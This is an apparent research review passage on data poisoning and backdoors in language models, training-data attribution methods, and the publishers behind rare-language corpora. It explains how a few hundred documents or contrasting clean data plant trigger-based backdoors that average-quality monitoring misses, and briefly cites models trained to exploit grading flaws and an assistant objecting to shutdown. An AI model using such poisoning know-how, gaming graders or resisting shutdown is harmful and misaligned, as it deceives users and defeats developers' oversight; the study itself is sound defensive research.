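Clean text has a different effect when it comes after the poisoned examples than when it is mixed in with them. In Pythia, the backdoor faded slowly during further training on clean data alone, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been distributed. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on all its poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Examples that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%.

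### Why dilution weakens some texts and spares others

These results seem to conflict with the dilution experiment of Wei and colleagues, in which models of a given size recalled planted texts less well when the training set was five times larger. Part of the explanation may be that Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the data together, so the larger model could make up for the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because 250 documents still worked when they varied the data fourfold at fixed model sizes of 600 million and 2 billion parameters.

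Part of the conflict disappears when we compare similar counts. At 256 copies, Wei and colleagues could perfectly distinguish planted texts from unseen ones in every model, even after 500 billion tokens. They saw the effects of dilution mainly at lower counts, and Souly and colleagues tested no count between 100 and 250. A fourfold increase in data could therefore have raised the requirement from 110 documents to 240 without changing the table above.

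**Competing text.** In the counting model, six documents have the most influence when no others cover the topic, as with a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else. Almost all the extra clean text in these experiments was unrelated to the trigger, so it did little to teach the model a different response. 100 opposing examples quickly weakened the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor, which fits this account, although it may have helped that they came after the poisoned examples. But Wei and colleagues' invented biographies had no direct competitors either, and dilution affected them more than the backdoors. The absence of competing text may explain why a few hundred documents are enough, but it can't explain that difference.

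**Larger models.** Under the threshold law of Gu and colleagues, a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples slightly outweighs dilution when model and data grow together. Between the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one, both grew by a factor of about 21.7. With the measured exponent of 1.152, the number of documents needed should change by

21.7 / 21.7^1.152 = 0.63,

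a fall of about a third, which is too small for counts of 100, 250 and 500 to reveal. The law was fitted to facts about people, so applying it to backdoors is a conjecture. It also fails for the runs in which only the data grew, since it predicts that four times the data requires four times the documents.

**Storage.** A backdoor may be much cheaper to store than a collection of facts. In Gu and colleagues' theory, only a fact's frequency *f* matters and not its length, but a rule can save far more than it costs. If a rule takes *K* bits to store and saves *S* bits each time it applies, then

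saving per bit of storage = *f* × *S* / *K*.

Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to store and saves 2,000 bits per document by improving the prediction of several hundred tokens. It is worth storing at a twentieth of the frequency that a birth date would need. These numbers are invented, and neither group measured *K* or *S* for a backdoor. But if the ratio of bits saved to bits stored is high, the backdoor is well above the storage threshold in all 72 models, while Gu and colleagues' hundreds of thousands of biographies are close to the threshold and compete for space.

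**Number of updates.** Even a rule worth storing takes time to learn, which may be why a few hundred documents are needed. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples. In their Pythia runs, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they were packed into fewer updates, with more in each batch. If they are right, absolute count would matter most for a simple, distinctive rule, and relative frequency for a large body of facts that compete for storage.

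In a larger training set, the copies of a text are further apart, so the model has more time to forget what it learned from one copy before it sees the next. Wei and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model forgot the texts it saw only in the first quarter of training, whereas the Pythia backdoor faded slowly. If models generally retain simple rules longer than specific details, adding other training text would weaken their memory of biographies more than it would weaken backdoors. But the two experiments used different models, texts and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

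### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

So far, clean text has either weakened the effect of poisoned documents or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean examples strengthened the effect. They built on earlier research showing that one copy of a model can pass a trait to another through training examples unrelated to the trait. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. After the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these exchanges, it never answered in German.

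They then trained it on the same 5,000 exchanges plus 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After this training, it responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The same number of updates on the 5,000 exchanges alone produced no German answers, so longer training was not the cause. With 100,000 poisoned exchanges and no clean ones, the rate never rose above 4%, so the amount of poisoned data was not the cause either.

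The effect also occurs when the training answers come from a book. In a second experiment, Michael received obsolete bird names from an American book of 1838 in 600 examples. Two small models trained only on these examples answered at most 10% of Michael's general questions in a nineteenth-century style. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use, the rates rose to 72% and 77%. The AI model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had marked as nineteenth-century in a related set of runs, and only 55.5% clearly qualified, but the increase is too large for this leniency alone to explain.

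The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, under a system prompt that asks for this. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to other questions under the same prompt were misaligned. The rate was 6.7% after training on only these examples, and 15.7% when they made up 20% of the training data and the rest was clean. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed at about 4%.

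The model gave German answers only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, it never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, but with 500 the rate of German answers peaked at 21% on average.

### A regression model of contrast

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In every poisoned example, the trait appears with both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, such as the name Michael. These examples alone can't show whether the task or the trigger predicts the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor.

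Let *t* be the part of the trait that the model links to the task and *g* the part that it links to the trigger, with the full trait equal to 1. With *n*_p poisoned and *n*_c clean examples, the regression chooses *t* and *g* to minimise

*n*_p(1 − *t* − *g*)² + (*a* + *q* *n*_c)*t*² + *c* *g*².

The first term is large when the model fails to reproduce the trait on poisoned examples. The constants *a* and *c* represent the tendency of training to keep the model close to its starting point. Clean examples add to *a* because they count against any link between the task and the trait, and *q*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely they resemble the poisoned ones. A name is a small part of a prompt, so the model's parameters must change more to make behaviour depend on it, and *c* is much larger than *a*. The minimum is at

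*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)).

Ordinary questions from Michael contain the trigger but not the task, so *g* is the share of the trait that appears in the answers. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500) and closely matching clean examples (*q* = 1), the formula gives the following values.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the trait shown after the trigger |
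|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 36.6% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 62.6% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76.0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 24.9% |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 25.0% |

In the first row, the calculation is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30). The 30 comes from the lack of contrast, and 5,000 clean examples reduce that term to about 0.3. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), the term stays at 30 however much the researchers add.

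The last two rows suggest another reason why the number of documents needed might stay constant. When there is plenty of contrast, the last term almost vanishes and the result depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, so ten times more clean data changes almost nothing. A pretraining corpus provides plenty of contrast because nearly all of its text lacks the trigger and reads normally. This explanation is a conjecture, since Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining and the constants are not measurements.

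The researchers also report cases where the regression fails. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With the larger number of clean lists, an average batch contained only a third of a poisoned example, and the regression does not model batches. It also predicts that poisoned examples alone should never have much effect, yet 100,000 of them taught the backdoor to Gemma 3 4B, another small open model.

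In a sparse domain, the content of the added text may therefore matter as much as its quantity. Suppose 500 pages on salmon farming share one verdict and one unusual phrase, and a developer adds thousands of neutral pages on fish farming to balance them. The model may then learn to give the verdict only when the phrase appears, and a general test of its views could miss this. Adding pages that use the phrase but reach a different verdict would be a more direct remedy. Both predictions extend the regression to opinions, which Clarke and colleagues did not study.

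### Where a constant number may not hold

Later experiments have found behaviours for which 250 documents are too few. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured a more complex behaviour after post-training. They found no effect from 250 documents in single runs with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and their main models went through no post-training.

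The share of the training data that is corrupted matters more clearly for a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying fractions of the training text, larger than those in backdoor studies, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. A few hundred documents can therefore install a response to one trigger while barely affecting a model's average performance, so a developer who monitors only the average is unlikely to notice them.

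Souly and colleagues' experiments were also limited in scale. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, about one twenty-third of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining. With larger training sets, the required number of documents could stay near 250, or it could rise so slowly that the range they tested was too narrow to show it.

The experiment closest to a test of opinions measured preferences between well-known companies, which are already widely discussed in training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, at fixed shares of the training data. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to sentences that differed only in which company they favoured. A model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 planted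 tokens, 0.01% of its data, and chose the favoured company 9.5 percentage points more often than an untouched model did. For a model with 709 million parameters, about 284,000 planted tokens made up only 0.001% of the data, and the shift was 11.1 points. The absolute amount of planted text may therefore matter even where there is competing text, though the larger model may also have learned more from each token. Instruction training then reduced the shifts to 5.5 and 1.5 points respectively. None of these studies measured a model's position on a contested moral question.

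## How can researchers trace an answer back to particular documents?

Training data attribution starts from an answer that a model already gives and estimates which training documents are responsible for it, whereas the experiments with planted texts start from known documents and measure their effect. The most direct method, leave-one-out retraining, measures each document's counterfactual influence by retraining the model without it.

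### Removing one report from an average

A simple average shows how much the number of other documents matters. Suppose a very crude model answers a question about deaths on salmon farms with the mean *m* of the figures in its *n* training reports. Removing a report with the figure *x* changes the answer by

(*m* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

If four reports give 10% and a fifth gives 30%, an answer that averages them is 14%. Removing the fifth changes the answer by (14 − 30)/4 = −4 percentage points, to 10%. With 50,000 reports and the same average, removing one that gives 30% lowers the answer by only about 0.0003 percentage points.

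A language model does more than average its sources, so no averaging formula gives the exact effect of removing a document, and retraining a large model for every document would take too much computation.

### The influence function

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

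The derivation begins with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss over all *n* documents, and at that minimum the average gradient is zero. Now give one document *z* a small extra weight *ε*. The minimum moves to new parameters *θ*(*ε*), where

average gradient + *ε* *g*_z = 0.

Here *g*_z is the gradient of the loss on *z*. Differentiating this equation at *ε* = 0 gives

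*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + *g*_z = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*^(−1) *g*_z.

The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Every document starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*n*. Multiplying the resulting shift in parameters by *g*_q, the gradient of the loss on the question and answer *q*, gives the influence function:

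rise in the loss on *q* after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) · *g*_q · *H*^(−1) *g*_z.

The document gradient *g*_z shows which parameters the document affects, and the query gradient *g*_q shows which parameters the answer depends on. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. It shrinks the document's effect on parameters that many other texts constrain, where the curvature is high, and enlarges it on parameters that few constrain. For example, if a model has two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 0.1, and both gradients are (1, 1), the product of the gradients and the inverse Hessian is 1/100 + 1/0.1 = 10.01. Almost all of it comes from the loosely constrained parameter. Single documents in a sparse domain can get high scores for this reason.

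The salmon average also shows where the approximation is weak. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the fifth report is 14 − 30 = −16 and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts a change of −16/5 = −3.2 points, but the true change is −4. They differ because the formula is meant for tiny changes in the data, and removing one report out of five is a larger change. With 50,000 reports, the predicted and true changes are practically identical.

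### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but developers stop training large models before that point. Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative curvature and added a small constant to make it invertible.

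With these repairs, the score now approximates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model slightly to predict *z* better, with a penalty for moving away from its present parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks, and they expect the scores to miss large reorganisations during training.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the curvature matrix manageable, in part by treating the network's layers as independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the matrix would have a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates it using two matrices of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other the gradients at its outputs. A refinement, EK-FAC, measures the curvature again along the main axes of this approximation. Grosse and colleagues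 compared EK-FAC's estimates with the nudged-model response in a language model with 810 million parameters. The estimates were about as accurate as those from a much slower standard method, and more accurate than those from multiplying the two gradients without the curvature matrix.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed a method called TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus. It computes a gradient for the question and for every document, and processes them all in the same way:

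- It divides each component by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
- It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients.
- It scales down directions that many texts share, including those that come from the wording of the test questions.
- It rescales the result to length 1.

The score is the product of the two processed gradients, so it measures the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. The rescaling stops documents with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list. But the score then only ranks documents, and no longer estimates how far the answer would move. Because a document's compressed gradient does not depend on the question, the researchers could store it and reuse it. They searched all 160 billion tokens of C4 for an 8-billion-parameter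 model. (Brazilek and colleagues' study of Wikipedia edits about animal welfare also relies on attribution tools.)

Retraining that model to check each result would have taken too much computation. Chang and colleagues instead gave the finished model one extra training step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages that TrackStar ranked highly raised that probability more than passages found by BM25, a standard text-search formula, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Some influential passages never stated the fact and seemed to teach the model which names or places are common answers to that kind of question. In larger models and after more training, the influential passages and the passages stating the fact overlapped more.

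Their tests also show that an easy benchmark can make a method look better than it is. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 at picking the right sentence from about 300 candidates, on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, does not assume that training reached a minimum. It treats each document's weight as an adjustable number, 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is absent, and differentiates the model's output with respect to these weights through the whole of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the result, the metagradient, as a list with one entry per document. Each entry is the rate at which the output would change with that document's weight. To predict the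 effect of removing any group *S*, MAGIC adds up the entries:

change in the output after removing *S* ≈ −(sum of the metagradient entries for *S*).

One metagradient gives predictions for every possible group of training documents, but only for one output. By standard measures, Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions of how outputs change with the training data are nearly exact. Their method follows the actual training run, whereas K-FAC and TrackStar mostly work from the finished model.

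### How text search differs

Researchers can search the training text without computing gradients. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of training text in real time. Neither method examines the model's internals, so each would return the same documents even if the model had never trained on them.

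In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts with both BM25 and EK-FAC. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so the agreement is far above chance, but most of the top documents still differ. When they left the Hessian out of the influence calculation, agreement fell to 1%.

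One proposed method uses text search to find candidate documents and influence estimates to rank them. Searching first leaves fewer documents to rank, which matters because estimating influence is slow. One prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors with a much smaller set of documents, and at the same rate a corpus of ten billion would take more than eleven years per prompt. However, the search may miss documents that share no wording with the answer.

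### How concentrated is the influence?

Grosse and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a language model's answers came from many training sequences together. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the sequences they scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. In a scan of 10 million sequences, that 1% would be 100,000 sequences. If a sequence has an influence of 1, one more copy of it would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. An influence of 0.1 corresponds to an increase of about 10%. In their 52-billion-parameter model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight questions they plotted had a sequence that reached 1.

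Their questions included how economists measure inflation and whether an AI assistant consents to being shut down. Both topics are well documented, so the result is weak evidence about sparse domains. Their finding about word order may matter more there. A sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. If the few pages on a subject all put the answer first, they may have little influence on the model's response to a question asked the other way round.

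*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics. The researchers scored 5 million documents for their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. For mathematical questions of the same type, the same documents tended to help every time, often because they showed the method. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

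Individual documents also had more influence on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But a factual answer doesn't necessarily depend on only a handful of documents. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence in mathematics than in factual recall, although Ruis and colleagues say the difference could be noise. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which agrees with the experiments on repetition.

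A random sample is also likely to miss the documents behind an obscure fact. Ruis and colleagues sampled 2.5 billion tokens, which would be about 0.04% of a training set the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text. If a fact appeared in ten documents, the sample would have about a 0.4% chance of containing any of them. The method would still return a top 500 even if the sample contained none of the relevant documents.

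Looking only at the highest-ranked document can mislead even when the search is broader. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) traced the confidence that models state in their answers. For each answer, they retrieved training texts about its subject and texts that merely resembled a statement of confidence, then compared their influence. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the most influential text was usually one that resembled a statement of confidence, but the texts about the subject had a higher average influence across the ten retrieved in each category.

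### Checking the rankings by retraining

In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published *Under the Influence*, the first systematic check of whether the pretraining texts that an attribution method ranks highly have the property an answer depends on. They split a corpus into sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern or the two names in a fact, and sentences without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property, then kept the questions that only the first model got right. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for those questions.

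They tested plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They left out MAGIC because it scales poorly to many questions. To isolate the property, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect one. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property for patterns such as "There are few cars", compared with up to 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, up to 35% had it in a corpus of openly licensed text and up to 26% in Wikipedia.

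Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn the reflexive pattern. For facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names, such as Paris and France, while 66% contained just one. Also, 22% of them were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 found the reflexive sentences perfectly but did worse than TrackStar on facts.

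Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, had tested the influence of related sentences a month earlier by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Each model had 67 million parameters and learned from up to 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers ranked all the sentences by influence, set aside those that contained the pattern itself, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest. They compared this with removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. For every pattern, accuracy fell further when the influential sentences were removed than when the random ones were. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

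A model's answer can therefore depend heavily on texts that never mention its subject. For a thinly documented moral question, those texts might be arguments about related questions, which an analyst would miss by examining only pages on the topic.

Dai and colleagues also propose using the fall in accuracy to measure concentration. If removing a fixed number of sentences lowers accuracy a lot, the model's knowledge probably depends on a small part of the corpus. Accuracy generally fell most for patterns that the models had barely learned. But for one pattern involving the word "only", the models scored 82% and lost 42 points more than they did after random removals. A model can therefore score well on a pattern even when its knowledge depends on a small part of the corpus. However, the experiment removed 60,000 sentences, or 2.5% of the corpus, so it doesn't show dependence on a handful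 of documents.

### When ten documents make the same claim

Individual scores understate a group's combined effect by an amount that depends on how redundant its documents are. Suppose each of ten documents independently has a 50% chance of teaching a model a claim, and one success is enough. With all ten, the probability that the model learns the claim is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

| Documents removed | Actual fall in probability | Sum of the individual scores |
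|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 9 | 49.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 99.9 points | 1.0 point |

More accurate derivatives don't remove the gap. If the documents' weights could vary smoothly in this example, even the exact slope would predict a fall of 0.7 points for the whole group. MAGIC also adds up slopes, so its accuracy on standard measures doesn't guarantee that it would identify such a group.

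Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by retraining models. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Most records were unique, but 100 of them came in five versions that differed by a single token. Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average. For a record with near-copies, the reduction was only 0.50, because about two of the other four versions were usually still in the training data. Yet the models reproduced the answers to records with near-copies far more closely (an average similarity score of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records), so the records they had learned best appeared the least important when measured individually.

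When several documents are nearly tied at the top of an influence ranking, they may be near-copies, and researchers should test them as a group. Meeus and colleagues found that the highest influence score was on average nine times the second highest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times the second highest for a record with near-copies.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, try to correct the sum itself. They add a term for every pair of documents in the group:

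effect of removing *S* ≈ sum of individual scores + (1/(2*n*²)) × sum of *κ* over all pairs.

Usually, *κ* is positive when two documents affect the answer in similar ways and negative when they affect it in opposite ways. Ten similar documents contribute ten individual scores but a hundred pair terms (counting both orders and each document with itself), so the correction grows much faster than the sum. In tests on six combinations of small classifiers and datasets, the corrected estimates tracked the results of removing groups of documents much better than plain sums did. Heo and colleagues did not run this test on a language model. The correction may also be too small when documents are highly redundant. In the ten-document example, a second-order correction to the smooth estimate raises the predicted fall from 0.7 to 3.0 points, but the true fall is 99.9 points.

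### Testing whether ten documents are responsible

Suppose an analyst suspects that ten web pages are the reason a model calls salmon farming cruel. High influence scores for those pages would justify an experiment. The analyst would first choose an outcome to measure, such as the difference in log-probability between two opposing answers. The questions used to measure it should differ from those used to find the pages, as they did in Dai and colleagues' study. Otherwise the pages may explain only the model's response to one particular wording.

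The analyst would then train models on four versions of the corpus. The first is complete. The second lacks all ten pages and their copies, translations and close paraphrases, because any that remain could keep the answer in place. The third lacks a matching set of other pages on salmon farming, with similar lengths and positions in the training order. If removing those pages has the same effect, the amount of text on the topic matters more than the original ten pages in particular. The fourth keeps the ten pages and removes everything else on the topic, to test whether they are enough by themselves.

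The removal test and the fourth version can give different results. If twenty pages independently make the same claim, removing ten may not change the answer, even though any ten would have been enough to produce it. Researchers who attribute an answer to ten pages should therefore specify whether those pages were necessary or only sufficient.

Each version also needs several training runs. If the outcome varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two averages of *r* runs has a standard error of *s*√(2/*r*). Detecting a change as large as *s* at two standard errors therefore takes eight runs per version, or 32 for all four versions. Dai and colleagues' typical run took 23 hours on one processor for a model with 67 million parameters, so even at that size the experiment would take more than 700 processor-hours.

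For a large model, researchers have to accept weaker tests. They can give the finished model an extra training step on each page, as Chang and colleagues did, but this shows only whether the page can change the model, not whether the model's answer came from it. They can also run the full experiment on a small open model instead. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affect small and large models in correlated ways. But when Grosse and colleagues traced an AI assistant's objection to being shut down, the training sequences ranked most influential for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with the answer, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme of wanting to survive. The pages that decide a small model's answer may therefore not be the ones that matter in a large model.

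## Who wrote the text from which models learn rare languages?

The training corpus for a rare language is small and every page in it has a web address, so researchers often don't need an attribution method to see who supplied the text. In many of these corpora, one or two kinds of publisher account for most of the pages.

### Scripture and encyclopedias

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) collected about 5 billion web documents in languages other than English from almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl and sorted them into 1,868 pairs of a language and a writing system. In about 70% of these pairs (1,320), more than half the documents come from sites devoted to the Bible or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible sites account for most of this.

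To get this figure, the researchers listed the web domains that supplied each low-resource language's documents and looked for domains that recurred across many languages. They labelled the most common ones by hand and identified about 40 Bible-related domains and four Wikimedia ones. Then they calculated the share of each language's documents that came from this list. The method misses religious text on other sites, such as a local church's blog, so the true religious share may be higher. But the list also includes all of jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Its magazines also cover non-religious subjects such as money, transport and technology, as Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) note in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*.

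The method counts documents, which may not be independent. A Protestant Bible has 1,189 chapters, so a site that gives each chapter its own page adds 1,189 documents from one book. The figure of 1,320 also gives every language-script pair equal weight. Of the 1,868 pairs, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, and seven Bible pages are a majority of a 12-document corpus. The figure therefore shows how many languages depend on these sources, but it is a poor guide to the make-up of the whole collection, which is mostly in large languages such as Russian and Chinese.

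A second collection, HPLT v2, shows how little text remains once the main source is set aside. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which covers 193 language varieties and draws on the Internet Archive as well as Common Crawl. The researchers grouped the most frequent domains in each language into classes and reported the languages with the highest shares. Combining those shares with the languages' document counts gives a rough estimate of the size of the rest of each corpus.

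| Language | Documents | Largest reported class | Share | Documents from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luba-Lulua | 1,083 | religious sites | 88% | about 130 |
| Tumbuka | 4,384 | religious sites | 94% | about 260 |
| Sango | 3,161 | religious sites | 88% | about 380 |
| Santali | 2,566 | Wikipedia | 90% | about 260 |
| Ligurian | 8,371 | Wikipedia | 80% | about 1,700 |
| Tigrinya | 64,690 | news sites | 48% | about 34,000 |
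| Turkmen | 171,000 | news sites | 32% | about 116,000 |

Burchell and colleagues note that African languages often get more than three quarters of their content from religious sites. Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has only about 260 documents from other sites. Souly and colleagues used a similar number, 250, to put a backdoor in every model they trained. Anyone who published 260 more pages in Tumbuka, on any subject, would double the non-religious part of the Tumbuka corpus if crawlers found the pages and filters kept them.

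These shares are approximate. When Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) released the next version, *HPLT 3.0*, they recalculated some figures for version 2. They put the religious share of the Bemba data at 72%, compared with 95% in the earlier paper. In version 3, the share is 100%.

Some of the concentration comes from duplication. Version 2 removed near-copies only within each crawl, so the same Wikipedia article could appear several times. Version 3 removed them across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, and the number of languages with at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven. Biblical sites still supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 languages. In the Tswana and Pedi data, "Jehovah's Witnesses" is among the most frequent phrases, which suggests that one organisation wrote a good deal of the text.

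### Broadcasters and state outlets

News organisations are the main source for some languages with larger corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited state media in the FineWeb collections and found that state outlets supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Russian and Chinese have far more state media pages, but the shares were only 1.0% and 0.2% because there is so much other text in those languages.

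The researchers started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to find the web addresses of each outlet's stations and newspapers, checked them by hand, and matched the resulting 1,183 addresses against the pages in the collections. A language's share is the fraction of its pages that matched.

"State media" in this count includes public broadcasters that governments fund but do not control. Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%), Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%) have state media shares close to that of Belarusian, but none of their state media pages come from controlled outlets. Controlled outlets produced 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, which is about 10% of all Uyghur pages, and about 5% of all Belarusian pages.

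State-controlled outlets don't necessarily take the same editorial position, because the controlled share can combine broadcasts from rival governments. The database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, as state controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year.

The audit covers only languages with more than 100,000 pages, so it leaves out the rarest ones. It also leaves out private outlets that follow a government's line and any state outlet whose address has changed since the page was collected. For Turkmen, the audit's 8.3% and HPLT's 32% measure different things, because HPLT's class includes all frequent news sites, whoever owns them. Neither figure measures whether such text affects a model's political answers.

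### Why so few publishers dominate

Many people speak languages in which hardly anyone publishes online. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies for *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* and found that most available datasets were either religious or extremely small. They attribute this to the languages being used mainly in informal settings. Ghana has 73 living indigenous languages, but the government sponsors schooling in only 11 of them, and about 90% of television programming that isn't in English is in Twi. Religious organisations translate into languages that schools, companies and newspapers mostly neglect. Nine of the 36 studies used text from the Bible.

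Guinea-Bissau Creole, or Kiriol, is an extreme case. More than 90% of the country's people speak it, but Rowe and colleagues found almost no public digital text in it apart from religious material and dictionaries. About 96% of the 38,578 sentences they collected came from the Bible or from Jehovah's Witnesses publications.

Researchers also favour text that is free to copy. Voice of America's articles are in the public domain, and *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), a news collection that includes them, has more text than Wikipedia does in 13 languages. Li and colleagues point out that state media usually publish large volumes of text and let people read it for free. A small independent newspaper with a paywall contributes little to such collections, even if it is the main news source for speakers of the language.

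The software that builds a corpus can increase the concentration. It learns to recognise the language of each page from labelled examples. For many languages, the only clean examples come from the Bible, and Penedo and colleagues give this as one reason why their corpora contain so much of it. A program trained only on scripture in a language will give other scripture the highest confidence scores, and may discard a football report or label it as a neighbouring language.

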